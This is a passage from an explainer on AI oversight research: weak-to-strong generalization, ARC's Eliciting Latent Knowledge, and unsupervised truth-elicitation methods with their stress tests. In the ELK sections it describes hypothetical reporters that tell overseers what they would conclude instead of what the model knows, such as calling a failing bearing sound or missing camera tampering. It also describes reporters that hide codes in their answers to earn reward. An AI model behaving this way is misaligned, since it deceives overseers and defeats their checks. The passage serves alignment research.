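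This is surprising, because the training rewards the student for reproducing the teacher's labels, mistakes included. To see how it can happen, suppose engineers estimate the median life of many similar designs, and the true median life of each is 12 years. Their estimates average 11 years with a standard deviation of 2 years, so their average squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. A student trained on these estimates can't predict the scatter, so it learns to answer 11, and its squared error is 1.

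The improvement of 4 equals the average squared difference between the student's answers and the engineers'. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) show in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* that this disagreement determines the student's expected advantage in much more general cases. They find that the student is more likely to beat its teacher if it learns something close to the teacher's average answer.

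Now suppose the designs really last 8 years and the engineers' estimates average 12. The engineers' squared error is 4² + 2² = 20 and the student's is 4² = 16, because the student has removed their scatter but kept their 4-year overestimate. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds the same pattern in a mathematical analysis of linear regression. The student filters out the teacher's noise, but anything the teacher is structurally unable to represent limits the student's performance. If the engineers never consider who supplied a bearing, the student learns to ignore the supplier too, even if it could have used that information.

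Other theoretical work shows how much the result depends on the details of training:

- Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that the student's error can shrink with the square of the teacher's. A teacher with a tenth of the error then produces a student with a hundredth. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement is smaller or disappears.
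- Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, find that a student with plenty of data corrects its teacher's labels early in training and can get worse if training continues. Without ground truth, developers would find it hard to tell when to stop.
- *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines misleading patterns like the logo colour. The student can handle them better than its teacher if exceptions to the pattern are as common in the data the teacher labels as in the data it learned from. The gain is larger when the teacher and student represent the data differently.

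These theorems are about simplified networks, and a large language model may behave differently. *Trust Functions* (2026) reviews the experimental evidence and reports that students still do worse than models trained on correct labels. Confidently wrong labels do the most damage when the new cases differ from the old ones, and can destabilise the student's learning entirely. For example, an engineer might label a new kind of bearing as if it were an old one. If the teacher instead chooses between 8, 12 and 16 years at random, averaging its answers gives the student 12, whatever the true answer is.

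### The reporter and the human simulator

The strong model might have learned the answer without any labels from the overseer, who would then only have to extract it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The paper's main example is a system that predicts what a camera will show. If someone tampered with the camera so that everything looked fine, the system might represent the tampering internally while still correctly predicting a reassuring picture.

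ARC imagines training a reporter, a second model that reads the first model's internal state and answers questions about it. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two reporters that this training might produce. A direct translator converts what the first model has learned into terms people understand, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. Suppose a vibration sensor has come loose from a test machine and its readings look normal, but the first model has inferred from the motor's power use that the bearing is failing. If someone asks whether the bearing is sound, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. The human simulator is another form of the instrumental policy, so training on cases where people know the truth can't separate it from the direct translator.

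In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to separate them. It received 197 proposals and gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. For each main type of proposal, ARC could still describe a case in which that type would fail.

One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary when the picture stays the same, because a human simulator gives the same answer whether the picture is real or faked. But a human simulator could use the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a different plausible answer each time.

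Developers could also penalise answers that change suddenly when the situation has barely changed. For example, a robber covers a camera with a picture of an undisturbed room, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the picture goes up between two frames. The robbery is almost the same as in the ninth attempt, but a human simulator changes its answer from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty fails if the system stores facts as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny internal change that reverses the meaning.

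Another proposal rewarded reporters whose answers help a separate AI reconstruct the first system's internal state. The reporter could earn the reward by hiding a code in its wording or in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

ARC looked for any conceivable failure, and some of its counterexamples rest on pessimistic assumptions about how systems work, so a rejected method might still work on a real system. But the results show that nobody had a convincing argument that any particular method must work.

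### Looking for consistent internal answers

Researchers have meanwhile tried to find truth inside real language models. Collin Burns and other colleagues introduced a well-known method, contrast-consistent search, in 2022. It takes a claim, such as "this solution is correct", and gives the model one version that ends in "yes" and another that ends in "no". A probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, turns each version into a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋. The search adjusts the probe to minimise

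(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

over many claims. The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 100%, and the second is small if the probe is confident. No one has to supply a label.

Truth has both properties, but so do other features. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that a probe that detects whether a character in the text agrees with the claim can score just as well. A probe that detects what raters would accept could also score well, because raters' errors can be consistent with each other, just as the answers of a system that halves every lifetime can pass consistency checks.

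Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for consistency among the labels a model gives to a whole set of examples. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives a set of labels the score

α × Σ log P(each label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions,

where the model supplies the probabilities and α is a constant that balances the two parts. Labelling every claim "true" would make the labels easy to predict from one another, so the method needs the penalty for contradictions. For a maths problem, two different answers can't both be right.

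The search usually starts with eight randomly labelled examples. It then picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally keeps one that lowers the score so it doesn't get stuck. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

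This worked as well as training on correct labels for school maths problems and questions about common misconceptions. When the task was to judge which of two answers was more helpful and harmless, it worked better than training on labels from paid workers. The researchers at first doubted the results because they seemed too good, so they repeated the experiments with files that contained no labels, and one researcher reproduced the findings with separate code.

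One of their tests resembles the overseer's situation quite closely. The model had to guess which of two blog posts had a male author. People were right about 60% of the time, and the method reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels. The model had learned a pattern that people couldn't label well, and the method extracted it without their help.

The researchers also tested the method on a task designed to make it fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. The method finds whichever concept stands out most to the model for a given task. For washing machines, that could be how long they last or which brands have a good reputation.

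### Stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual tests are too easy. They tried several methods under harder conditions. These included contrast-consistent search and a method similar to Internal Coherence Maximization that needs less compute. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, in which researchers train a probe on simple statements whose truth is known, such as claims about which of two numbers is larger, and then apply it to harder questions.

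The first test added distracting features to maths problems. When the text mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Another test applied the methods to political statements to identify which were factually correct. Nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

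The second test measured how well the methods detected malicious computer commands after seeing examples that were all or nearly all safe. The easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those examples, produced the best result. On a large model, it had an 87% chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. On a smaller model, that chance fell to 67%. No other method exceeded 75% on either model. Records of washing machines in their first two years are similarly unbalanced, since about 98% of the machines still work.

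The third test matters most for predictions without ground truth. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer. A good method would give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and put the opinions in the middle, but every method was roughly as confident about the opinions as about the maths. An overseer who asked how long a machine would last could therefore get a confident answer, with no warning that the system had no way of predicting it.

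Combining many probes, or mixing the unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard ones, helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, such as Wen and colleagues' full procedure, which may be more robust. They warn that without correct answers to test against, a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

### From true or false to 12 years

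These elicitation experiments all used classification tasks. No published study seems to have tried the methods on numerical forecasts, such as a probability or a lifetime. Xu's theory of weak-to-strong generalization applies to squared error, so it covers numerical forecasts in principle, but the student still learns from a teacher whose labels carry some information about the answer.

Contrast-consistent search would need changes before it could handle forecasts, because it rewards confidence. Suppose the system estimates a 50% chance that a unit lasts 12 years. A probe giving 50% to both that claim and its negation would have a penalty of (0.5 + 0.5 − 1)² + 0.5² = 0.25, while one giving 99% and 1% would have a penalty of only 0.0001. The search would therefore push the probe towards certainty about an uncertain event, whereas a proper scoring rule would favour reporting the 50% estimate.

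Developers could avoid this by asking about the probability itself. "This design has more than a 50% chance of lasting 12 years" is either true or false according to the system's own estimate, even though nobody knows how long the machine will last. Similar claims for other years and percentages would trace a survival curve, and developers could penalise contradictions in which ten-year survival is more likely than five-year survival. Researchers could try this on old machines or on forecasting questions that resolve within months, and compare the Brier scores of the elicited probabilities with those of the system's ordinary answers.
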